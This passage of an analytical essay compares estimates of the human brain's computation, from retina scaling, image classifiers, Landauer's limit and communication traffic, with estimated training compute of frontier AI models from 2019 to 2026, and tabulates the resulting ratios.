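| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Number of synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |

Brain estimates scaled up from the retina range from 10^12 to 10^20. Part of the spread comes from the retina's weight, which published sources put at anywhere from 0.02 to 0.4 grams. The estimates also differ partly because researchers disagree about how to scale. Moravec preferred mass and volume because retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, while Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the emulation roadmap, argued for counting neurons.

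The network figures also depend on how many cells the computation is divided among, which the table does not show. The salamander network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to simulate one second, and nearly all of that goes on processing the image, so predicting extra cells adds very little computation. Dividing by the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment gives about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. Dividing by 2,500 cells, the number of pixels in the input image, gives about 10^7. Carlsmith uses 10^7 and admits that he has no clear basis for choosing the number of cells. Using 5 to 15 cells instead would raise every estimate from that network 200-fold.

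He suspects the networks are much larger than they need to be. It would surprise him if the functions Moravec left out multiplied the compute by 10,000 or more. An image classifier can label larger, full-colour pictures ten times a second with about half the FLOP/s that the salamander network uses to process a black-and-white image 50 pixels across. The networks also try to reproduce the output of individual cells, which may be harder than doing the retina's job. But the researchers tested the networks on a narrow set of scenes, so the networks might be too small to imitate a retina in all conditions.

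Neither retina figure is a proper bound on the brain's compute. Moravec's is closer to a lower bound for the retina itself, because it covers only two of the retina's functions, but scaling it to the whole brain could make the estimate too high or too low. The retina also probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, so an estimate of human lifetime compute scaled up from it may leave out much of what a child's brain does to learn.

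### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, is more like the rest of the brain. Carlsmith compared it with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to use few FLOP. The network's five guesses per picture include the right label about 95% of the time, which is roughly human accuracy on the same test. It uses 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

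Getting from there to the whole brain takes two more numbers:

brain estimate = 10^10 FLOP/s × extra compute for truly human-level vision ÷ share of the brain used

| | Share of visual cortex used | Share of the brain's neurons | Extra compute | Brain estimate, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
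| High | 1% of the primary visual cortex | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith calls these two inputs "very made-up", but there is some evidence for the first, the share of cortex. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, where visual processing in the cortex begins. In about half of the neurons, the picture on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in firing, and the average in that half was 28%. A model built from an image classifier could account for about half of this explainable variation. Multiplying the three fractions (half, 28% and half) gives 7% of the area's activity. Using 7% instead of 1% would lower the high estimate to between 5 × 10^15 and 5 × 10^16.

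However, a share of variation is not a share of computation, and the latter may have no true value. The visual cortex does more than label pictures. In mice, neurons that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements, and their response to an identical image depends on where the mouse thinks it is in a maze. Carlsmith compares estimating the share of computation to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. This estimate is the weakest step of the functional method, and it is weaker still for tasks that are spread more widely across the brain than vision is.

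The extra compute is also uncertain. Barbu and colleagues found that image-recognition networks did 40% to 45% worse on ObjectNet, a set of everyday photographs designed to remove the usual clues, than on other tests. A later network that coped better uses about 100 times as many FLOP as EfficientNet-B2. People also recognise far more than the test's 1,000 categories, including particular objects such as a specific mug. Carlsmith multiplied the 100 by another ten to get his top figure, and says he pulled the ten out of thin air. Starting from a network that locates every object in a picture, instead of one that labels the picture, would raise the starting compute 300-fold.

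I would not treat any row of the table as a floor or a ceiling.

Together, these estimates give a central value with a very wide margin of error. Carlsmith takes them as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't much too low. If the brain needed far more than 10^17 FLOP/s, EfficientNet-B2 would have to be using only about a thousandth of the compute needed to match 1% of the primary visual cortex.

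Other researchers have applied the method to other tasks. Eric Drexler assigned speech recognition at least 0.1% of the brain and translation 1%, and his comparisons with software give 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, he concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s. Kurzweil used a program that locates sounds and got 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check these figures, and each depends on a guess about how much of the brain the task uses.

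All of the networks in these comparisons date from 2020 or earlier, which matters because a functional estimate depends on the machine as much as on the brain. If a new classifier reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the FLOP, the brain estimate would fall by the same factor, even without new evidence about the brain. The method also assumes that the brain uses as many FLOP as the machine for the same work, so it can't show which is more efficient.

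### Twenty watts and the cost of erasing a bit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much information any device can erase with that much power. When a computer resets a memory cell to zero, two possible states of the cell become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total disorder fall, so the device has to release some heat into its surroundings to make up the difference. Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. It is k × T × ln 2 joules per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10^-21 joules:

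20 watts ÷ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit = 7 × 10^21 bits per second

By loose estimates, perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep. Accounting for this would lower the limit to 4 × 10^21, a correction too small to matter much here.

How many FLOP/s this allows depends on how many bits each FLOP erases. At one bit per FLOP, the limit is 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. An ordinary 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits, which lowers the limit to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Current digital circuits also erase about 500 bits in the intermediate steps of an 8-bit multiplication, so the limit for a machine built from them is 10^19 FLOP/s.

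These would be hard limits if the brain performed ordinary FLOP, but there is no reason to assume that it does. A computation erases nothing if its inputs can be worked out from its outputs. For example, a multiplier can keep one of its two inputs along with the product, and dividing the product by that input gives the other. In theory, any computation can be made reversible with modestly more time and memory. If the brain did a lot of reversible computing, it could stay within Landauer's limit while doing work that would take a computer more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s to reproduce.

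The physicists Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan told Carlsmith that this was unlikely. Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of discarding information, as when someone dodging a rock reduces trillions of photons to a choice between left and right. Kaplan expected about one erased bit per operation in computing systems generally. Christiano was less sure that erasure is the default, and suggested that brains might have relied on reversible operations from the start if evolution had found useful ones.

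Carlsmith finds the arguments from the brain's hardware stronger. Reversible computing needs components that waste almost no energy, but a single spike in the cortex dissipates more than 10^10 times Landauer's minimum for one bit. The brain is also warm and noisy, and it moves chemicals by diffusion, which always loses energy. Christiano was very confident that the brain must spend at least ten molecules of ATP, the fuel of cells, to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, so his assumption implies that it performs at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

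Some biological processes use energy efficiently. Kempes and colleagues calculated in 2017 that cells build proteins at only about ten times the Landauer limit, and Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought that some processes in the brain might come close to reversibility. Carlsmith also notes that the hardware arguments barely use Landauer's principle. They rest on a judgement that one FLOP is worth at least as much as the smallest useful thing a neuron can do with its energy, which is plausible but is not a law of physics.

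The limit method therefore gives a soft ceiling. It is well below the 10^25 FLOP/s in the emulation roadmap for tracking the small molecules in every cell, which suggests that matching the brain's abilities doesn't require that much detail. But it doesn't settle the argument over dendrites, because the figure of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s from imitating every neuron with a deep network is above the 8-bit ceiling and below the one-bit ceiling. Over a billion seconds of learning, a ceiling of 10^21 FLOP/s allows 10^30 FLOP, a million times the central figure.

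### Traffic between neurons

Large computers often spend much of their time moving data while their arithmetic units are idle. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, suggested that the brain probably has the same problem and proposed comparing brains and computers by their internal traffic. She measured this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark that scores a supercomputer by how many connections it follows per second as it searches a huge random network of points and connections.

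AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats each neuron as a point, each synapse as a connection and each spike through a synapse as one connection followed. This gives 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts examined eight supercomputers, which performed 500 to 600 FLOP for every connection followed. If brains have the same ratio, which AI Impacts had not investigated, the estimate becomes about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

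Matching connections to synapses is the weak step, and it also makes this estimate less of an alternative to the mechanistic method than it seems. The brain's TEPS figure is a count of spikes through synapses, so the calculation is the mechanistic method with about 500 FLOP per spike through a synapse, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. The 500 comes from supercomputers. Computers have come to do more arithmetic per unit of communication over time, so a newer set of machines could well give a higher estimate for the same brain.

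Christiano's version of the method compares the brain with a single V100 graphics chip. He estimated that the brain moves about 10^9 bytes a second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. The V100 can move more in both cases. If designers of similar skill built two machines with similar communication, a reasonable first guess is that the machines would do similar amounts of computing. That would put the brain at or below the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

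That guess depends only on comparing communication. The last column of the table is 10^14 FLOP/s multiplied by the number of V100s that would match the brain on each resource, assuming one byte of memory per synapse.

| Resource | V100 | Brain | Implied brain estimate, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 3 × 10^11 bytes/s | 10^9 bytes/s | 3 × 10^11 |
| Power | 300 watts | 20 watts | 7 × 10^12 |
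| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes/s | 10^11 bytes/s | 10^13 |
| Memory | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 |

The answers differ by up to seven orders of magnitude, with no obvious reason to trust one row over another. The communication method is meant to give a central value, but Carlsmith had not vetted its estimates and gives them little weight. He included them mainly to encourage others to work on the method.

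### How independent the methods are

Most of the estimates Carlsmith takes seriously fall between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. This agreement is less impressive because the methods overlap a good deal. The TEPS estimate uses the same spikes as the mechanistic method, and scaling up the retina by synapses uses the same synapse count. The networks that imitate retinal cells and the network that imitates a cortical neuron also have the same possible flaw, since a researcher may need a large network to predict something simple.

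The estimates also share contributors. Amodei suggested the arguments that led to both the mechanistic and the functional estimates. Christiano supplied the comparison with the V100, the limit based on ATP and several arguments for simple neuron models. The visual cortex estimate is arguably the most independent check, because it starts from the measured compute of a working machine, but its range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 is wide enough to agree with almost any mechanistic estimate. The limit method assumes the least about how the brain computes, but it gives only an upper bound.

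### One investigator's probabilities

Besides judging 10^15 FLOP/s more likely than not enough, Carlsmith puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%.

His appendix gives more detailed probabilities for a narrower question, which is how many FLOP/s it would take to run a model with one unit for every neuron and one connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain.

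| FLOP/s needed | Probability | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | about 15% | Fewer spikes than he assumes, or less than one FLOP per spike, and everything else cheap |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% | About one FLOP per spike, simple neurons, and little extra for learning |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% | Up to 100 times more, for learning and for more complicated neurons |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% | Synapses that need constant updating, or neurons as complex as large networks |
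| Above 10^21 | about 5% | A serious mistake in the usual picture, or a brain that FLOP are bad at imitating |

Only about 60% of the probability lies in the range Carlsmith calls plausible, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with 25% above it and 15% below. The chance that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for this kind of model is 45%, so the median is slightly higher. It is about 2 × 10^15 if the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each row, though Carlsmith gives it as around 10^15. His main statement is more confident because it covers any software, and a machine that does what the brain does without copying its neurons might need much less compute.

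These probabilities are degrees of belief, with no record of similar cases to check them against. Carlsmith formed them by weighing the arguments of the 30 or more experts he consulted and giving some credit to their intuitions, rather than by averaging their opinions. Some of the experts took much higher numbers seriously or declined to choose. Another investigator could have talked to the same people and moved 10 or 20 percentage points from one row to another without making an obvious mistake. Carlsmith says his own numbers were still shifting in the last stages of the project, and he suggests that others collect expert opinion in a more standardised and representative way.

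## The training compute of frontier models, 2020 to 2026

A developer can know quite accurately how much compute it used to train a model, and the open questions about what to count are small next to those about synapses. But most developers of frontier models don't publish the total. Epoch AI maintains a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The list had 33 models by mid-2025. Epoch AI took only one of the figures directly from the developer's announcement and estimated most of the others. For eight models, it gives no figure but judges that they are above the threshold.

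### From the size of the model

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so running the model costs about two FLOP per parameter. Training adds a second pass through the model in reverse, which costs about twice as much as the forward one. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

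training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever a developer has published enough to do so, according to *Estimation*, its guide to filling in the model database. In the guide, Epoch AI also tests the shortcut on the 2017 translation model that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models. Adding up the arithmetic layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut, with 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.5 × 10^18, about a third too high. Most of the excess comes from the tables that turn words into lists of numbers, which hold many parameters but need almost no arithmetic. Those tables are a tiny share of a model the size of GPT-3, so the error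 is smaller.

The formula can also be used to estimate training tokens from compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by six times the number of parameters gives about 16 trillion tokens. Llama has a little over twice as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on about 50 times as much text, so most of the 120-fold growth in compute between the two came from data.

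A mixture-of-experts model has much of its network divided into separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them to process each token. The formula should therefore include only the parameters active for each token. If an eighth of a model's parameters are active, using the full parameter count would overstate its training compute eightfold.

### From the chips and the time

When the developer hasn't published the model's size, an outsider can sometimes count the machines instead:

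training compute = chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak rate that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or each other. Epoch AI takes 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) gives a higher range of 40% to 70% for frontier models.

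Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 V100 chips for one day. At a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and 30% utilisation, this is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed the utilisation and the number format because OpenAI had not published them.

A frontier run uses far more hardware. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and trains for 90 days (about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds) at 40% utilisation:

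200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

At 30% utilisation the estimate would be 4.7 × 10^26, and at 70% it would be 1.1 × 10^27. That is a difference of about a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the brain estimate. The errors are much larger when nobody outside the company knows how many chips it used, or for how long. If a developer reported everything, or if utilisation is the only guess, Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3 of its estimate. The factor rises to 10 with more guesswork, and to 31 when the hardware and the training time are also guesses.

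Its guide gives GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an example of the worst grade, because the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP comes from second-hand reports about the chips and the duration of training. Taken literally, a factor of 31 would allow anything from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The list of large models gives the same estimate a milder label, "low-precision". One outside hint that the estimate is about right comes from Inflection AI, a smaller developer, which said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, 10^25 FLOP, which would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10^25 or more. This hint depends on how well Inflection knew a number that OpenAI hadn't published.

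### From test scores and prices

For many models, including several from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Epoch AI did not know the size or the training hardware, so it estimated training compute from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it plotted the scores of models with known training compute against that compute and fitted an S-shaped curve, since scores start near the bottom, climb, and flatten towards the top. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score, and took the median over all the benchmarks.

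Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, leaving each out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen-2, the method gave 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP against a true 3.0 × 10^24. For DeepSeek-v2, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 against 1.0 × 10^24. One likely reason for an overestimate like the one for DeepSeek-v2 is that a developer with better methods can get the same score from less compute. Epoch AI limited this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It didn't try the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering and so score better than their training compute would predict.

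Compute estimates inferred from a model's ability can't be used to test whether models with more compute have more ability, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of that analysis.

Training costs can also help estimate compute. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, Anthropic sent the business professor Ethan Mollick a correction to something he had written. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used comments like this to derive a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with a best estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. Its figures for Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and about $500 million, imply a similar rate of roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

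Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, imply different amounts of training compute. Its benchmark estimate is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a later article on OpenAI's models, it used $200 million as a round figure for the model's main training phase, and said in a footnote that it expected the cost to be only slightly below Grok 4's. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, those amounts would pay for between 2 × 10^26 and nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or three to eight times the benchmark estimate.

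### The runs from 2019 to 2025

The table lists training runs by year of release. The AlphaStar figure is the one Cotra used. The other figures, except GPT-3's, are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute, FLOP | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | DeepMind | 2019 | about 10^23 | Cotra's estimate |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens |
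| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Second-hand reports of chips and time |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | The developer's announcement |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, perhaps several times more | Test scores |
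| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, time and company statements |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Mostly company statements |

The training compute of the largest run grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or a little over fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. In September 2026 it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, though there may be larger runs that have not been disclosed.

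Game-playing programs reached this scale before language models did. Epoch AI identifies DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, as the first models above 10^23 FLOP. No other model came close until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. Epoch AI lists no game-playing program above 10^23 FLOP after 2017, so its estimate for AlphaStar is presumably somewhat below Cotra's round figure.

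The largest training run of a given year has often not produced the best model. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even as the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Llama 4 Behemoth, which used 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP by a preliminary estimate, didn't clearly beat rivals trained with less.

### Reinforcement learning and the case of GPT-5

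Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful. An increasingly important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour whatever led to success.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using them could cut pretraining compute tenfold and still get the same performance. For example, if GPT-4.5 had taken $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, a developer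 using the new techniques could match it with $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

Each whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as much as it could because doing the same to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more time than the company had, with Anthropic ahead of it at coding.

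Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to estimate. Generating an attempt at a task requires only the forward pass, which takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. If the developer then trains on the attempt, that takes the usual six, for a total of eight. A discarded attempt still uses two. To estimate the total, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made and how many the developer trained on, and developers rarely publish either number.

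Epoch AI cites an estimate that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months. After that, total training compute could grow no faster than the developer's supply of chips. Epoch AI therefore predicted that growth in training compute would resume and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

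Whether post-training is counted can also depend on how the developer describes it. Epoch AI's database counts the compute used to train any pretrained model the developer built on, but puts fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, in a separate column. A long phase of reinforcement learning could go in either place.

### What is known about the models of 2026

OpenAI has not disclosed the total training compute of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says the model was the company's first trained on more than 100,000 GPUs (the graphics chips used for AI) and declines to discuss its size or architecture. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) at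 one point mistakenly calls them 100,000 server racks. At about 120 kilowatts each, that many racks would need 12 gigawatts, and the largest data centre Epoch AI knew of that September had about 1.1 gigawatts.

The chip count allows a rough estimate. Each of these Nvidia Blackwell chips peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI ran 100,000 of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total would be 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Neither the duration nor the utilisation is public. A 60-day run at 30% would give 4 × 10^26, and 120 days at 50% would give 1.3 × 10^27.

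*AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, which falls inside that range. This agreement is weaker evidence if the Times also worked from the public chip count.

Anthropic has said a little more about its own models, though it gave only an upper limit. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a December post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP and in many cases "considerably less". The company clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. The claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, pointed out that this leaves room for exceptions. He thinks that the larger Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well.

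Nesov's reply is also a good illustration of how far an outsider's estimate can move. He had guessed that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. His inputs were 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of text for each of them, and the formula gives

6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

After Anthropic's statement he lowered the first input to 450 billion and the second to 60, which gives 7 × 10^25. Neither change is large, but the amount of text in his calculation scales with the model's size, so the compute scales with the square of that size. He has no direct evidence for either set of inputs. He chose the new ones partly to fit the statement and partly to keep Anthropic's likely profit margins plausible.

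There appear to be no public estimates for Google's Gemini 4 or xAI's Grok 4.7, so the best available limit on their training compute is what the largest data centres could perform. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site in December 2025 could complete over 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. That is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, or 1.3 × 10^27 in 90 days. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee to more than double this by the end of 2026, which would allow a 90-day run of at least 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's September 2026 list, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At roughly 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, it could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

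A company could exceed these totals by training for longer or linking several sites. Few companies would give a whole site to a single run, though, because they also need chips for research and customers. A frontier model might also need much less compute. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, a developer could build one in 2026 with 10^26 FLOP or less, which is at most a twentieth of what the largest site could have done in three months.

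Growth seems to have slowed. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth would have raised that to about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP 14 months later, more than the largest site could perform in 90 days. If the Times figure is right, Astra used less than twice as much compute as Grok 4. Epoch AI had projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, two years after Grok 3 became the first. That number is harder to reach if most Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. A larger undisclosed run would mean that growth has slowed less, or not at all.

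### Fewer bits and borrowed training

Epoch AI counts every operation as one FLOP, whatever its precision. Developers mostly used 32-bit numbers before 2019 and have since moved to 16 bits or fewer, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. According to Nesov, older Nvidia chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, and the new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast. Two companies could therefore use identical chips for the same number of days and report totals that differ by a factor of two to four, and the company with the larger total would not necessarily have the better model.

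Van Berkel puts a current 72-chip rack at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, or 7 × 10^15 per chip. Using that instead of the 16-bit rate would raise the estimate of Astra's training compute from 8 × 10^26 to 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Low precision is arguably no disadvantage in a comparison with the brain, because Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for a synapse.

Training compute also leaves out much of the work that went into the training data. A developer can have a large model write text and then train a smaller one on it. If the large model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one 10^25, the usual count for the small model is 10^25, though it could not exist in that form without the large one. Adding the two would overstate the small model's compute if the large model also supplied data for ten other models and served paying customers. Epoch AI raises this problem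 in its article on GPT-5 and offers no solution. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8, one of the Claude models below 10^26, learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. The human total similarly covers only the learner's brain, not those of the parents, teachers and authors who supplied the lessons.

### One run and a laboratory's whole compute

A model's training compute excludes the months of smaller runs before the final one, in which researchers test new methods, run into bugs, abandon some designs and scale up others. Epoch AI found, from media reports, that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to such experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers.

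Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including final runs, and about $9 billion in 2025. Pretraining GPT-4.5 would account for 4% of the 2024 total at Epoch AI's round figure of $200 million, and under 10% at nearly $500 million, the upper end of the range above. These numbers are rough because Epoch AI worked from press reports of OpenAI's projections and had to assume how the company spread the cost of its chips over several years. If final runs are such a small share of research compute, GPT-5 could have had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 and still have used more compute in development, as Epoch AI thinks likely.

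Laboratories seldom own all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the chips each company uses for research and for serving customers, whether owned or rented. Total spending has grown very quickly. Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*, includes an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

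At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, $10 billion would buy 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the 10^26 that Anthropic gives as the limit for most of its 2026 models. The true multiple could be higher, because newer chips cost less per operation, or lower, because some of the money went on buildings and power and much of the computing went to customers. Anthropic has not said how much was left for research.

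## How the ratio changes with the brain estimate

The table gives the compute ratio for seven brain estimates, each multiplied by a billion seconds of learning. The GPT-4 and Grok 4 columns use Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The last column uses the New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10^27 FLOP, rounded up. That figure is the least certain of the three because OpenAI has disclosed neither the total nor the model's size.

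| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Human lifetime compute, FLOP | GPT-4 ratio | Grok 4 ratio | GPT-6 Astra ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,100 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 210 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 21 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | 2.1 | 50 | 100 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.21 | 5 | 10 |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | 0.021 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

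At the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, GPT-4 used about 20 times a person's compute and Grok 4 about 500 times. At 10^17 FLOP/s, GPT-4 used a fifth of a person's compute and Grok 4 used five times a person's compute. At 10^21 FLOP/s, roughly what it would take to imitate every neuron with a deep network, a person used 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4 and almost 50,000 times as much as GPT-4.

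### The break-even brain estimate

Dividing training compute by 10^9 seconds, as for PaLM earlier, gives the break-even brain estimates of GPT-4 and Grok 4:

GPT-4: 2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Grok 4: 5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^9 = 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s

GPT-4's break-even point is near the top of Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. If the brain runs at 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, GPT-4 used less compute than a human upbringing, even if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is correct. Grok 4's break-even point is five times the top of the range, so every brain estimate within the range implies that Grok 4 used more compute than a human upbringing.

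That makes the claim that models have passed the human figure much safer than it was in 2023, but only for the largest runs. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. At a brain estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s, its ratio would be between 0.5 and 2. Vladimir Nesov's revised guess for the same series, 7 × 10^25 FLOP, gives a ratio of 0.7.

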